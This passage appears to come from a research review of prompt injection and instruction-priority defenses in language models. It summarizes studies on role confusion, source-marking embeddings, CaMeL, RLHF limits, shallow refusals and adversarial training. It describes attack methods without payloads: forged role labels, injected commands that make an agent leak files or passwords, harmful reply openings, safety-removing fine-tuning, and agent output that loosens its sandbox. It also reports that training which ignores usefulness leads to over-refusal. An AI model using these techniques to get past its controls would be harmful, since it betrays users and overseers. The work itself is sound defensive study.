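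Whether a model can set that coordinate correctly depends on who can write the labels. If users can type them, an attacker can copy anything a developer might write, including the labels. Identical text gives identical vectors, so the distance drops to 0 and the best guesser is right half the time. The impossibility argument is sound here, and no training can fix the problem, unless the developer's text always has a known length, in which case a model could still use position.

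Pant and colleagues treat labels as something an attacker can forge in this way. But an application can reserve the label tokens, so that its software never produces them when it converts a stranger's text into tokens. A typed imitation of a label then becomes ordinary characters. The last real label before a token identifies its source, and an attention layer can in principle find that label and copy it into the spare coordinate. In the three-word language, each word becomes a pair such as (system, "the") or (tool, "the"). No pair occurs under both sources, so the error falls from 25 percent to zero, whatever words the attacker chooses.

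Reserved labels are already common. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that Llama 3 uses them, but worry that a signal carried by so few tokens fades over a long text.

To support their assumption, Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the vectors for system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarity within each group to that between groups. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They read values like these as evidence of substantial overlap, but unlike total variation, this measure can be low even when the groups do not overlap. If the trusted vectors are at 0 and 2 on a line and the untrusted ones at 1 and 3, all equally likely, the guesser never errs, yet the discrepancy is only about 0.38 with the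 same kind of similarity function. The samples also differed in content as well as source, so the measurement could not isolate the effect of a label.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested this more directly by training simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using a model's internal vectors. They made the task hard by replacing half of the data passages with instructions. In ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers became reliable after several layers. The vectors at that point evidently contain a good deal of information about a token's source, even though the starting vectors contain none.

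### Reading a text without obeying it

The next step of the proof is that a useful model must read the user's text, so some attention must fall on that text at the position where the model writes its reply. The attention layer's output there is a weighted average of vectors from trusted and untrusted tokens, and Pant and colleagues conclude that untrusted text enters the computation behind every control decision.

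Untrusted text enters the attention average, but it need not change the model's decision about permission. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, topic and permission. Trusted tokens contribute (1, 1) and receive 0.7 of the attention, and untrusted tokens contribute (5, 0) and receive 0.3. The average is (2.2, 0.7). If the user raises the untrusted tokens' topic value from 5 to 50, the average topic value rises to 15.7 and permission stays at 0.7. An attacker could still lower the permission value by writing text that draws attention away from the trusted tokens. If untrusted text received 0.9 of the attention, permission would fall to 0.1. A layer that can read the source label could prevent this by computing permission with a separate attention head that gives untrusted text almost no weight.

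Pant and colleagues assume such arrangements away as exceptional when they argue that a difference inside the model nearly always changes its behavior. That would be reasonable for randomly chosen weights, but training searches for exceptional ones. The change in behavior can also be tiny. When they tested five known kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused the harmful request every time. The replies differed in length and phrasing, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not violate semantic-faithful control.

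### What finite training leaves uncertified

A request can be encoded in unlimited ways, and training covers finitely many of them. Pant and colleagues pick an encoding that training did not include and rightly observe that correct behavior on the others doesn't guarantee correct behavior on this one. They then conclude in their proof that the model's decision on this encoding differs from its decision on one that training included, which is a much stronger claim.

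Nobody can test a calculator on every pair of numbers either, and getting some sums right does not prove that it will get the next one right. It may still be correct for every pair, and an engineer can establish this by examining the circuit. The model with a zero output matrix likewise has semantic-faithful control over every encoding, because its reply probabilities never depend on the prompt, even though its attention layers process the user's text. This model is useless, but it meets the theorem's conditions, and training could produce it.

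So tests and training examples alone cannot certify a ranking. This is close to the theorem's careful wording, that no mechanism inside the shared network can "guarantee" the property. The abstract's claim that perfect prevention is impossible does not follow. Real models have violated the property, though. Pant and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which adding meaningless strings made several aligned models comply with harmful requests they had refused. These experiments are strong evidence about those models, independent of the theorem.

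Pant and colleagues place several designs outside their result:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which exchange information only through a restricted interface;
- attention with fixed types or masks, so that untrusted positions cannot feed into protected computations;
- a policy engine outside the model that decides on tool calls, routing and memory;
- a permanent source tag on every token, which users cannot write and no layer can alter.

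A reserved label only partly satisfies the last condition. Users cannot write the label, but later layers can still ignore or overwrite the information it carries.

### The role a model perceives

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used models' internal vectors to measure how much the models rely on role labels. A classifier trained on real conversations could learn either label or style, because the two normally go together. User messages sound like questions and requests, and tool output sounds like documents. They therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped each passage in every role label: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. Since the text was the same under every label, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could learn only what the labels changed.

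The classifier for gpt-oss-20b identified the roles well in a real conversation about growing tomatoes. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83 percent when Ye and colleagues removed all the labels. When they instead put the whole conversation inside a user label, it was 85 percent, and the classifier gave the same passages a 2 percent probability of being user text.

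The test was repeated on 200 conversations and four models, this time with a tool label on the user messages, as if they had come from a web page.

| Model | Read as user text, with a user label | Read as user text, with a tool label | Read as tool text, with a tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
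| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If a model relied on labels, its middle column would be near zero. For system messages, position mattered more than the label. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text at the start of the input registered as almost entirely system text, while a correctly labeled system message placed 100 tokens in registered as about 5 percent system text. This is probably because position, style and label agree in nearly all normal conversations. System messages come first and user messages have a recognizable style, so a model can usually infer the role without using the label.

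Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", the model's internal vectors. Their table supports a weaker claim, since the tool label shifted every reading in the right direction. A linear classifier also measures only one feature for each role. Style can overwhelm that feature while another still encodes the label, which would be consistent with the results from Zverev and colleagues' classifiers. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that models contained enough information to follow the system message but gave it too little weight.

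### From misreading to failure

If misread roles cause injections to succeed, the classifier's readings should predict which attempts work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent based on gpt-oss-20b leak a file while it summarized a web page, varying only the text around the harmful command. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of the attempts where the classifier read the command as least like user text, and in 70 percent of those where it read the command as most like user text.

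The surrounding text sometimes explicitly claimed a role, so the readings might have reflected only that claim. Ye and colleagues controlled for this in a regression, and the reading still predicted success. By their estimate, each 10-percentage-point rise in the reading multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Another experiment tried each of 313 harmful requests twice, once with text that imitated a trusted role and once with the same argument in a plainer style. Across these 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the group with the weakest role confusion to 90 percent in the group with the strongest.

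The readings were also informative, though less so, about ordinary conflicts between system and user instructions. Ye and colleagues used them to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user's instruction in each of 160 prompts. Given one prompt where it did and one where it did not, the readings ranked the pair correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for prompt length and 50 percent for chance.

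This is much better evidence for a misreading problem than the inseparability theorem is, but it has limits. Changing the words around a command may affect a model's reply without changing the role the model perceives. The classifiers cover four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the prediction experiments cover only the smallest. Even when the command looked most like a user's request, 30 percent of attempts failed, so something besides the perceived role was protecting the agent.

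### Scoring separation from the outside

Most users of commercial models cannot see internal vectors. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, defined a measure that needs only replies. Let g(s, d) be the model's distribution of replies to a task s and some data d, and let x be an extra instruction. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

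D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ),

where D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. It compares what happens when the extra instruction sits in the data with what happens when it sits in the task. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores 0, because it receives the same text either way.

Nobody can compute this average over all possible replies, so a practical score approximates it by checking for a telltale word. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a product review, and an extra instruction asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model answered the question. Among the cases where the word appears when the question is part of the task, the score is the share where it does not appear when the question is part of the data. If the word appears in 800 of 1,000 replies when the question is in the task, and in 240 of those 800 cases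 when the question is in the data, the score is 560/800, or 70 percent.

No model tested on the set of 9,160 such items achieved high separation. Rewording the prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. The questions are harmless and were not optimized as attacks, so a model with a perfect score could still have a high worst-case violation rate. A model that made no use of its data could also score perfectly on both separation and usefulness, because usefulness is measured by how often the telltale word appears when the question is in the task. The always-refusing program exploits the same kind of loophole.

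### Marking the source on every token

If the label at the start of a message has too little effect on the model, a developer can mark each token instead. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to every token's embedding, with one vector each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The application chooses the vector, so an attacker cannot set it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions and tested it on data containing four kinds of injection. With special label tokens alone, the model resisted 51 percent of injections on average and 7 percent of the most effective kind. With the added vectors, it resisted 66 percent on average and 40 percent of the most effective kind. Its general ability score changed by less than a point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

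ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees by taking the coordinates in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The method adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 51,800 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 points higher than those of versions that had reserved markers and a prompt explaining them, and usefulness stayed about the same in most cases. Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain, answered only 25 percent of the test questions even when they belonged to the task, down from 45 percent, though it did slightly better on a broader test of ability.

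They also tried the added vectors of Wu and colleagues and found no consistent benefit. For Llama 2 13B, the injection rate on a version of the same test fell from 45 to 44 percent. Different training data and a stronger baseline may explain the disagreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the added vectors and the rotation let a classifier identify every token's source perfectly at the first layer. With the added vectors, the classifier's accuracy fell in later layers to about what it was for an ordinary model. It held up better with the rotation.

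In one of their tests, which closely resembles the PIN example, the developer's text contains a password and forbids revealing it, and the attacker's text is marked as data.

| Model | Separation score, ordinary | Separation score, ASIDE | Password revealed, ordinary | Password revealed, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
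| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Better separation did not reliably protect the password, and the smallest Llama model leaked it slightly more often. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early instance of the separation their theorem requires. Attackers could not forge the source marks in these models, but the models still leaked the password about half the time. To follow a ranking by source, a model must be able to distinguish the sources, but it must also have learned to act on the distinction, and nobody had trained these models on conflicts.

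The marks had a causal effect. When Zverev and colleagues gave a misplaced instruction the embeddings of a real one and changed nothing else, an ASIDE model carried it out almost twice as often.

### Taking the decision away from the model

An application can also avoid relying on the model to tell who wrote an instruction. Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL in 2025 that works this way. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails or web pages and returns values for the program to use. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

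Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The program fetches the page, has a second model summarize it and displays the result. The page's text never reaches the model that chose these steps, so no wording on the page can add a step that sends an email. This guarantee holds whatever probabilities either model computes, as long as the software and the policy are correct and the request came from the user. It covers only actions, so the page can still cause a false summary or supply the wrong date for a meeting.

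The restriction also makes the assistant less useful. A user may want it to "do everything on the list in Anna's email", but no program can specify those steps until something has read the email. The application then has to decline, ask the user to approve the steps, or let the email influence the plan and give up part of the guarantee. Someone must also write the policies, and if they are too strict, users get constant requests for approval and may start granting them without reading them.

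Zverev and colleagues see such systems as complementary to their method. A model that separates instructions from data well would make fewer mistakes in areas the outside software does not cover, such as the content of a summary.

### Official positions on a full solution

Government advice has moved toward enforcement outside the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes systems built on language models as "inherently confusable". It advises developers to manage the risk through design and operation, and to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do without using a language model.

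In SQL injection, an attacker enters text into a form and a database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that the technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this the key difference between SQL injection and prompt injection. The agency thinks prompt injection may be much worse than SQL injection and harder to counteract, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

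OpenAI took a similar position later that month in a post about its Atlas browser. The company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve the problem completely.

Both statements are expert judgments about current systems, not theorems, and the NCSC's "might never" leaves open the possibility that a different architecture could solve the problem. They also concern complete solutions. Even if some attacks will always succeed, an organization can reduce how many do and how much damage they cause, as it does with fraud.

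*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar, later statement by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel told a conference in June 2026 that models still have no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries within a single sequence of tokens. He urged companies to monitor agents and contain them quickly instead of counting on prevention.

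Fogel also described failures of outside enforcement. In some attacks, a list of preapproved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to confine it. An outside policy gives a guarantee only if it forbids the harmful action and the model cannot rewrite the policy.

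## How the training method changes the limits

Enforcement outside the model cannot cover everything a reply contains, so the model's learned ranking of instructions still matters. Some impossibility results hold for every training method. For example, short prompts cannot produce all longer outputs, whatever the model's parameters are. Other results depend on whether forbidden replies keep a probability above zero after training, whether a permanently bad component remains, and whether good behavior carries over to prompts outside the training data.

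### The optimum that RLHF aims for

In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model as it was after instruction fine-tuning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where the language is known to be reasonably good.

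For a fixed prompt, let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of the reply y, r(y) its reward, and q(y) its probability under the new model. Training tries to maximize

Σ q(y) r(y) − λ D(q‖ref),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β.) The best possible q is

q*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

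r(y) = λ log( q*(y)/ref(y) ) + λ log Z.

Substituting this into the objective leaves

λ log Z − λ D(q‖q*).

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so q = q* is the only maximum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives essentially this derivation in an appendix, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same formula and several related results.

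An exponential is always positive, so q* gives a positive probability to every reply that the reference model could produce. Su and colleagues use this to explain why safety training leaves harmful replies in a model's support. This method cannot achieve exact robustness unless the reference model already has it.

The formula still allows very small probabilities. Suppose refusing to reveal the PIN earns 10 more reward than revealing it, and λ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a leak by e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the reference model leaks the PIN 10 percent of the time, the trained model leaks it about twice in ten billion replies.

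If that reward gap held on every prompt, an attacker could succeed only by finding a prompt that makes the reference model extremely likely to leak. If no prompt raised the reference model's odds of leaking above 1,000 to 1, the new model's worst-case violation rate would be about two in a million. A prompt that raised those odds to ten billion to 1 would make the new model leak 95 percent of the time.

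### Scoring the text or scoring every reply

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the exponential of the reward as evidence. RLHF is then easy to compare with the mixture theorem, in which the prompt is also evidence. The outcome depends on where training applies the reward.

Suppose training scores only whole texts and gives everything the ill-behaved writer produces a reward 10 lower. That writer's weight falls by a factor of about 500 million but stays above zero. At β = 5, the theorem's attacker needs only four more sentences to make up the difference.

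Suppose training produces the same gap for each reply after every possible prompt, including prompts full of bad text. If the reference model's odds of a bad reply never exceed 1,000 to 1, each further bad reply has a probability of at most two in a million, however many came before it. The probability of N bad replies in a row shrinks toward zero as N grows. A permanently bad component would keep that probability above some fixed positive number, so this model has no such component and the theorem does not apply to it.

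Actual training does not guarantee the optimum or the gap. Developers cannot list all replies, so they train on sampled replies, and only for prompts in a training set. On an unfamiliar prompt, the gap might be smaller, or the reward model might score the leak higher.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only raises the probability of refusals the model could already produce, and is therefore unlikely to work on attacks unlike those in training. The premise agrees with the formula, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. A change in probability may or may not carry over to new prompts, and only experiments can show whether it does.

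### A safer reference

Su and colleagues blame the penalty because it keeps the new model close to a reference model that still produces harmful replies. They change the penalty only for harmful training prompts. The new model answers the prompt as written, but the penalty compares its answer with what the reference model would write if the prompt began with a request to follow community guidelines and ethical standards.

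This replaces ref(y) in the formula for q* with the reference probability after the safer prompt. If the reference model leaks the PIN with probability 0.1 normally and 0.01 with the added request, the starting odds of a leak are 11 times lower. At λ = 0.5, that has the same effect as adding 1.2 points to the reward gap. Su and colleagues prove that their method eliminates any harmful reply to which the reference model gives zero probability after the safer prompt. A softmax model without truncation gives every reply a nonzero probability, so in practice the method can only make harmful replies rarer.

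They tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same optimum but learns from pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. The attack figures below are averages over a direct request and ten kinds of attack.

| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Helpfulness score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
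| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| DPO with the safer reference | 36.95% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The last row uses the most effective of four wordings. The least effective wording reduced HarmBench success only to 41.9 percent and did slightly worse than standard DPO on AdvBench. Adding the request to every training prompt, harmful or not, mostly made the model less safe. So the reference matters, but the formula would permit a failure rate far lower than 37 percent if the reward gap were large on every prompt.

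### Refusals a few tokens deep

Training can also have little effect on part of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

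Much of the models' safe behavior depended on the opening words of their replies. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. The chat version behaved well by default, but it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time when its reply started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when it started with the first 40.

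A model protected only at the start of its replies can look safer than it is. Suppose training reduces the probability of a leak's first token to one in a billion but leaves the probability of the rest of the leak, given that token, at 0.9. The leak almost never happens in testing, but an attacker who finds a prompt that gets the model past the first token will succeed nine times in ten.

The optimum q* would usually not have this weakness, because it weights continuations by their rewards just as it weights whole replies. Suppose that after a harmful opening the reference model breaks off and refuses 1 percent of the time, and that the reward for breaking off is 10 higher than for continuing. Under q*, the odds of continuing are then about 1 to 5 million, down from 99 to 1. Shallow protection therefore seems to come mostly from how training approximates the optimum, and the KL penalty alone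 doesn't explain it.

Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so fine-tuning data contain no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what would follow.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the effect to the size of the learning signal at each position. Once a refusal has begun, even a pretrained model predicts the rest of it well. For example, if the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.001, its training penalty is 6.9, compared with 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that updates from the pretrained model mainly change the early tokens.

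To make the protection deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies to 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behavior.

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
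| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized prompts, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model improved most on the failure that the new examples resembled. Optimized prompts, which the examples did not include, still worked nearly one time in five. The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

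More recent methods go further in the same direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard form. Most of this advantage persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies, and finds that training changes the assessment most, especially close to the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who can influence the assessment has a new target.

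### Training against an attacker

A developer can cover more prompts by searching for ones on which the model fails. Adversarial training runs this search during training. Guo and colleagues applied it to instruction priority with IH-Challenge.

Each IH-Challenge task consists of a higher-ranked message, a blank space for a lower-ranked one, and a short Python program that checks the reply. One task requires the model to protect a PIN, another to write valid JSON, and a third to avoid certain words. OpenAI explains that the tasks are deliberately easy because a model that understood the ranking might otherwise fail when the instructions were too complicated.

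Guo and colleagues used programs as graders because language models make mistakes when they judge conflicts. In one of their examples, the system message specified the label "positive" and a lower-ranked message specified "Positive". The model correctly wrote "positive", but the language-model judge scored the attack as successful.

During training, a second language model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker. It writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current model, and revises it using the grader's verdict until its budget runs out. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed the grader more likely. The attacker's parameters stay fixed, but its messages become harder to resist because the model in training improves and the attacker gets feedback from each attempt against it.

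The search helps because reinforcement learning can only penalize violations it samples. If a message causes a violation once in a million replies, a batch of eight replies will almost certainly contain none. If the attacker finds a message that causes one in 30 percent of replies, 94 percent of such batches will contain at least one.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way:

| Measure | Before | After |
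|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against adaptive human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Benign IH-Challenge tasks handled correctly | 79% | 100% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The figures for unsafe behavior come from tests with a safety policy in the system message. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions barely changed. The model's score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 percent.

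The failure rate on the 16 benchmarks fell by 63 percent, and the success rate of the 127 human attackers fell by 68 percent. The attackers usually competed for a shared bounty of $510 per target. The similarity of these reductions suggests that the training did more than prepare the model for a fixed list of prompts. It also helped on tasks and attacks that differed from those in training, contrary to the prediction in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*.

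The choice of training tasks also mattered. Some IH-Challenge tasks present a harmless request worded to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7 percent, but the average score on tests of avoiding needless refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. Because the reward no longer required the model to be useful, training moved it toward the program that always refuses.

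Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train a new, stronger attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as it trained, though more slowly when an output monitor also checked the replies. The original training had therefore left weaknesses that its own attacker did not find. Guo and colleagues propose training the model and attacker together, which might find more of these weaknesses but still could not check every prompt.

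None of these tests measured how the log-odds of a violation change as an attack gets longer, so they can't show whether adversarial training caps the user's influence or only lowers the initial log-odds.

### Thinking before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and a developer can let them write more steps without retraining. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more steps help OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. They point out that such training requires knowing what changes an attacker might make to a prompt, and nobody can list them all in advance.

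In the simplest tasks, the prompt contains an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model has to ignore. The attacker writes the passage and tries to make the model answer with 42, with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, measured in tokens or attempts, the attacker's success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more. In another test, a web page contained instructions to output a particular word, and more reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

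This is hard to reconcile with a literal version of the mixture theorem. As in the waluigi example, text that an exact mixture writes for itself cannot change the ill-behaved writer's weight on average. If that writer has a weight of 0.3 after the prompt and always answers wrongly, the final answer is wrong at least 30 percent of the time after one step of reasoning or a thousand. The o1 models improved with more reasoning, so they probably did not work like such a mixture on these tasks. (The compute setting might itself count as evidence for the well-behaved writer, which would weaken the argument.)

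According to Zaremba and colleagues, a reasoning model needs to separate the parts of its input to resist attacks. There also has to be a rule for settling conflicts between them, and the model has to know that rule and apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the ability to apply the rule. A model that mistakes text on a web page for a message from its user can reason at length and still follow the wrong instructions.

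Ambiguous rules were the clearest exception. When an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to the grading, because a reworded request often asked for information that the policy allowed. Instructions such as "help without giving away the answer" leave much more room for this kind of rewording than a PIN rule does.

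Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Some prompts made o1-mini reason much less, and its failure rate rose. They had less effect on o1-preview. Except at the lowest compute setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. When attackers could set a few input vectors directly and without limits, they almost always succeeded, although ordinary users have no such access.

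Raising o1-preview's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts forty human testers needed to break its content policies, from 11.0 per success to 22.6. There was little difference among the settings in between. The testers did not know how much reasoning the model was using. Prompts that had worked at a different setting succeeded 36 percent of the time at the lowest setting and 19 percent at the highest.

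*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But if an attacker could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. For example, a model may repeat the PIN in its reasoning while deciding to protect it, and longer reasoning makes this more likely.

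*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning computation helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most. Zaremba and colleagues emphasize gains on inputs far from the training data, but both findings can hold if an unfamiliar attack combines familiar parts. In that case, reasoning would extend the coverage of adversarial training but could not replace it.

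### Leaving knowledge out

The methods described so far leave a model's knowledge in place and change when the model uses it. Developers can instead remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that, in models with downloadable weights, this filtering builds in safeguards that hold up when someone modifies the model.

Refusal training offers little protection against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. A few steps can restore access to knowledge a model already has, but if the model never acquired the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it too.

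Filtering the training data can make a model extremely unlikely, though not unable, to describe a dangerous procedure. It also makes it harder for a prompt to steer the model toward that description. A prompt can still make the description likely if it contains the missing facts, but the attacker must then already have them or get them from somewhere else, such as a web page that the model reads.

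Filtering might also weaken the mixture theorem's premise for some behaviors. If an ill-behaved component comes from abusive forums, removing those forums from the training text could remove most of the component's weight. But other text can teach similar behavior, so removing one source might not eliminate the component.

Instruction priority gives a training-data filter much less to remove. A PIN in the system prompt arrives after training, so no filter could have caught it. Prohibited actions are even harder to filter out because they can be identical to legitimate ones. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward an email to Anna, and the assistant does so by calling a mail tool. If the same request came from a web page, the violation would be the same tool call. A model that had never learned to forward emails would be safe from this injection, but it also couldn't do what the user asked.

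Following instructions is the skill a deployed model most needs, but it should follow instructions from users and not from web pages. Filtering out training examples in which assistants obey web pages might make a model less likely to do so. But a model trained only on conversations without conflicting instructions has had no reason to learn which source should take priority. The ASIDE models were trained without such conflicts, and they often gave away the password.

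Filtering dangerous procedures out of the training data can still limit what a successful injection achieves, because an attacker who takes control of the model can't easily obtain them from it. But the attacker can obtain the contents of any inbox the model has access to.

On the premises that training can affect, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Do violations keep a nonzero probability? | Does a permanently bad component remain? | What protection on new prompts depends on |
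|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a KL penalty | Yes, if the reference model gives them one | Not if the reward gap holds after every prompt and the reference model's odds are limited; unknown in practice | The reward gap carrying over to those prompts |
| Training on harmful openings that turn into refusals | Yes | Less likely, since the model learns to recover | How closely an attack resembles the training examples |
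| Adversarial reinforcement learning | Yes | Unknown | How good the attacker in training was |
| More reasoning | Yes | Probably not on the clear-cut tasks tested | Clear rules, correctly identified sources and reasoning that an attacker cannot cut short or read |
| Filtering the pretraining data | Yes | Possibly not for behavior learned only from the removed text; obedience to any source is unaffected | The prompt not supplying the missing knowledge |

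## What tests of instruction priority under attack have found

Experiments are needed to show whether a trained ranking of instructions carries over to unfamiliar prompts, and the results depend heavily on how hard attackers try to break it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 100 percent on one benchmark for ignoring instructions planted in tool output. In another test, attackers who could make 200 attempts got past the same model most of the time.

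### Conflicts without an attacker

The simplest tests give a model two incompatible instructions and check which one it follows. *IHEval* (2025) ranks four sources: the system message, the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation and tool output. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, models performed much worse when the sources conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that models responded more to claims of social authority than to the ranking.

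Zeng and colleagues found that models followed the system message at most 18 percent of the time on the *Control Illusion* conflicts. Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 70B followed the system message 14 to 18 percent of the time with one framing of the prompts and 4 to 5 percent with another, compared with 7 to 11 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Zeng and colleagues found that in a typical failure, the model's attention fell mostly on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. Their editing method, which can shift weight toward either instruction, showed that the weight a model gives to a stretch of text helps determine which instruction it follows and isn't just a side effect of the decision. When they reduced the weight of an instruction backed by a high authority and increased that of the competing instruction, the models followed the high-authority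 instruction only 8 to 23 percent of the time, down from 31 to 61 percent.

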